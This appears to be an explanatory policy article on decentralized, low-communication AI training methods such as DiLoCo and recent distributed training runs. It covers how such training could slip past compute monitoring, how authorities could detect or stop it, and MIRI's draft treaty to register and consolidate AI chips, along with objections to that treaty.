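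A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, makes these exchanges much rarer.

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many steps, for example 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how much its weights have changed in total and sends that difference to the other sites.
4. The sites average the differences, update the shared model and start the next round from the result.

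The chips inside each site still exchange gradients at every step over fast local links. Only the traffic between sites falls.

With this method, 500 steps of separate work teach the model slightly less than 500 steps of joint work. The first DiLoCo experiments, from 2023, found only a small loss, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If each further eightfold increase loses a third of what remains, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a run at one site.

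### A bandwidth example

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, each update takes two bytes per weight, and a training step lasts 10 seconds. Each update is then 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. The table shows the average connection speed a site needs to send it.

| Method | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 200 GB | 10 seconds | 160 Gbit/s |
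| Exchange every 500 steps | 200 GB | 83 minutes | 0.32 Gbit/s |
| Exchange every 500 steps, with four-bit values | 50 GB | 83 minutes | 0.08 Gbit/s |

The first speed requires a dedicated fibre link, while a good home connection can handle the last. Google DeepMind's figures show a similar drop for a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, which needed 0.84 Gbit/s across eight data centres instead of 198 Gbit/s, according to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*.

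The example counts only the data a site sends, but the site also has to receive the other sites' results. If it downloads a separate file from each of 20 others, it receives 20 times as much as it sends. The averages also hold only if data moves in the background while the chips keep training. If the chips stop and wait, sending 50 GB within a one-minute pause requires almost 7 Gbit/s.

Memory is another limit, because in DiLoCo every site needs room for the whole model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, since the chips also store gradients and running averages. A model with 100 billion weights would need 1.6 terabytes at each site, the memory of 20 H100s. Developers can split a model between sites, but then the sites have to exchange intermediate results much more often.

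### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run and compares it with two earlier ones, INTELLECT-1 by the company Prime Intellect and Consilience by Nous Research. The table gives estimates of each run's computing, based on a standard rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data.

| Model | Weights | Chips | Operations | Share of time spent computing |
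|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Not given | 3 × 10²³ | Not given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 160 B200s in 20 groups | 5 × 10²³ | 94.5% |

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run, and at least 70 participants did at some point. Each group trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging results. To keep the exchange short, each group sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its changes, rounded to two bits each, which reduced each update to about 2 GB. It saved the rest for later rounds.

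Lidin and colleagues say the groups' download speeds did not exceed 500 megabits a second. That is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds, because downloading 2 GB from each of 19 other groups at that speed would take about 10 minutes. Computing would then take up about 67% of the time, not 94.5%.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on almost twice as many tokens. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the slow connections reduced the model's quality.

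Google DeepMind (2026) reports a smaller but better-controlled test, in which it trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In its experiments, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo matched conventionally trained ones on benchmarks.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and frontier runs have probably grown since. Even a modest conventional project can use more computation than the Covenant run. Marin, an open research project, began training a model with 535 billion weights in August 2026 and expected the run to take about three months (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 NVL72 racks and will need about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, between five and six times as many as Covenant-72B.

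### How far could it grow?

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It expects bandwidth to be less of a problem.

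Epoch AI estimated the limits of such training from other projects that pooled people's computers. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' machines, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly enough to train GPT-4. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of that value could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than were used to train Grok 4. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and a training project would need a comparable reward to attract that much investment.

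A rich developer trying to avoid regulation would not need volunteers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Robi Rahman's simulation of this case. In the simulation, less than $4 billion of hardware, split into groups too small to trigger monitoring, could perform more than 10²⁶ operations, the highest threshold in current regulation.

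A group of 16 H100s costs about $500,000, so $4 billion would buy roughly 8,000 groups. A government could afford that, but it would also need thousands of addresses and people to install and repair the machines. Rahman therefore recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and limiting unregistered hardware, rather than relying on a size threshold alone.

### One company with several huge campuses

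Few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity, which gives large companies a different reason to spread out. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. About 4,800 km of new fibre would connect them. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres, and training would take at most 5% longer.

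The fibre in this design is fast enough for the sites to exchange gradients at every step, so they don't need DiLoCo. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

These sites would be easy to find, since even the smallest would draw 300 MW. Inspectors would have to visit 23 sites but deal with only one company. They could also measure the traffic between campuses. In Epoch AI's model, each link carries 30 times as much traffic as a large transatlantic cable, and that volume would be very hard to explain as anything but training. The main risk is that a regulator judges each campus separately, though the November 2026 export rule already counts linked data centres together.

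To stop a run that exchanges gradients at every step, an authority could order the company to disconnect the fibre between the campuses. The campuses could still serve users, but they couldn't continue the joint run without a different training method. A run that uses Decoupled DiLoCo is much harder to interrupt because the remaining sites carry on when one fails. In DeepMind's simulation of a run on 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, 88% of the chips' work was useful with this method, compared with 27% with standard methods. To stop such a run, an authority would have to shut down every campus, and if some were abroad, it would need the company or other governments to cooperate.

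### Many small professional clusters

If a developer divided 10,000 H100s among 100 rented rooms in different cities, each site would look like an ordinary business from outside, so investigators would depend on sales records and tips. But finding one site could lead them to the others, because its computers hold the addresses it sends results to. In the Covenant run, every participant uploaded its updates to storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company, which could have identified the accounts. A more careful developer could pass the data through intermediaries in several countries.

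Inspecting the sites one by one could also mislead inspectors. At a single site, they would find 100 chips training a model, which might be legal for a cluster of that size. The evidence of a larger project would be in the model itself. Inspectors would have reason to look for other sites if saved copies of the model from two sites had almost the same weights, or if a model had been trained on far more data than 100 chips could process.

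Sensors inside a cluster would still work because its chips keep the regular rhythm of training, but monitoring the outside connection would become less useful. A fixed set (a block of chips with a slow outside link) would need 27 minutes to send full gradients at 1 Gbit/s. With DiLoCo and four-bit values, it could send its update in under seven minutes and would need to do so only once every 83 minutes. A slower link would help, but Covenant's compression would shrink the same update from 50 GB to less than 3 GB.

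Shutting down some of the clusters would only slow the project. The Covenant run continued as participants came and went, with an average of 17 contributing at any time. To end such a run, authorities would have to stop most of the sites or seize whatever coordinates them. They would also have to secure the saved copies of the model so that the developer couldn't restart elsewhere.

### Volunteers' consumer cards

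A gaming card has too little memory to hold a large model, so volunteers have to split the model itself. Each computer handles a few layers and passes the results to the next. This becomes more practical as models grow, because doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the calculations but only doubles the data passed between computers. Pluralis Research, a company that develops these methods, has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on a volunteer network.

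Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that volunteers face no fundamental technical obstacle to training models together, even though internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its demonstrations are still small. Covenant-72B is weak evidence that people could train models at home, because each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, the equivalent of a professional server.

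Authorities would have little chance of finding thousands of gaming computers by their power use, and inspecting them would mean entering people's homes. A training project that used them would be much easier to find, because it would have to recruit volunteers and distribute software. That makes a secret project unlikely, unless someone uses malware to take over the computers.

Covenant's community training run over the internet depended on Cloudflare's storage and on software that chose which updates to accept. An authority could have disrupted the run by blocking either. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes this kind of training as having no central point of control, which may be true of future projects. If volunteers replaced the storage and the software with systems spread across their own computers, an authority would have to persuade or compel internet providers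 to block the traffic, which would be slow and easy to evade.

### Why a finished model spreads more easily

Sites that serve a finished model can each load their own copy and answer users without communicating with each other, so 100 single-server sites can serve 100 times as many people as one. If authorities close 99 of them, the remaining site will work as well as before. Authorities also can't rely on a developer to withdraw weights it has already published. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat limits on releasing dangerous models as essential to most plans for a halt.

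Part of training now has the same advantage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer uses the best attempts to improve it. Generating those attempts is inference, so distant sites can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on more than 800 groups of chips. The sites that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model.

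Sites that generate answers for training are a problem for any system that permits inference but restricts training. A sensor at such a site would correctly detect inference, even though the site was helping to train a model. Inspectors would need to know where the answers went. A site that sends all its answers to one company's computers, rather than to thousands of customers, would warrant closer inspection.

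### The plan to bring chips together

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, would address this by moving most AI chips into monitored sites. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Each country would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

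The memory limit is meant to hinder distributed training. At 16 bytes per weight, 1,280 GB is enough to train a model with about 80 billion weights, so a developer using unregistered groups would have to split a larger model between them. Each group in the Covenant run would have slightly exceeded the computing limit, because its eight B200s count as about 18 H100-equivalents.

The largest clusters come first, because they could break the training limits soonest and are the easiest to find.

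| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Registered by | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | They can stay if the site becomes a monitored facility |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | The plan gives no default |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | They move to a monitored site |
| More than 16, up to 100 | Year 2 | They move to a monitored site |
| 16 or fewer | Never | They stay with their owner |

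(The treaty text itself is stricter and gives countries 120 days to register and bring together every cluster above 16.)

Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could also buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved early. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as scrap.

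The limit of 16 is low so that a small cluster would need a long time to break the rules. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Linking 24 such groups with DiLoCo could cut the time to reach 10²⁴ to about a month, or somewhat longer because training across separate groups is less efficient.

The draft would forbid this, since it counts chips as one cluster if a network lets them work together. It also counts them as one if the links between servers exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, but DiLoCo can run on less than a hundredth of that speed. Inspectors would have to find out what the groups were doing, because they could not tell from connection speed.

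### Costs and objections

The plan would stop a lot of research that nobody currently considers dangerous. It would ban new models on the scale of Marin's open model and DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, unless officials granted an exemption. A university training a much smaller model, with just over 10²² operations, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that a threshold set too low would waste "a huge amount of value".

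The draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, 16 H100s today would match 430 three years ago, and the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one over the next three years to keep pace. The treaty would then have to cover gaming computers, which its drafters consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. They propose slowing the research instead, which would require monitoring what scientists work on, including through interviews and intelligence gathering.

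Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, because officials could examine the code and all the data for each monitored training run, including any medical records or trade secrets. The draft would require logs of their access and bar inspectors from taking data away, and its lighter rules for sensitive sites rely more on automated checks. These protections would reduce the risk of leaks, but companies and governments would still have to show officials from a rival country some of their most valuable work.

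The drafters also concede that a government could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that without a treaty, ten people or fewer might end up controlling a superintelligent system, which would endanger freedom far more. That reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks such a system is likely, since anyone who doubts it would see the treaty as creating new surveillance powers to guard against a remote threat.

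Getting states to agree may be the hardest part. According to the treaty proposal, neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. The two countries would initially form the treaty's executive council, each with a veto, and other members would have much less influence over the rules. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips and could face sanctions.

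Bringing chips together also makes them easier to disable, which the draft describes as an advantage because it would deter cheating. A government that feared an attack or a sudden shutdown by a rival might see the same vulnerability as a reason to keep its chips scattered.
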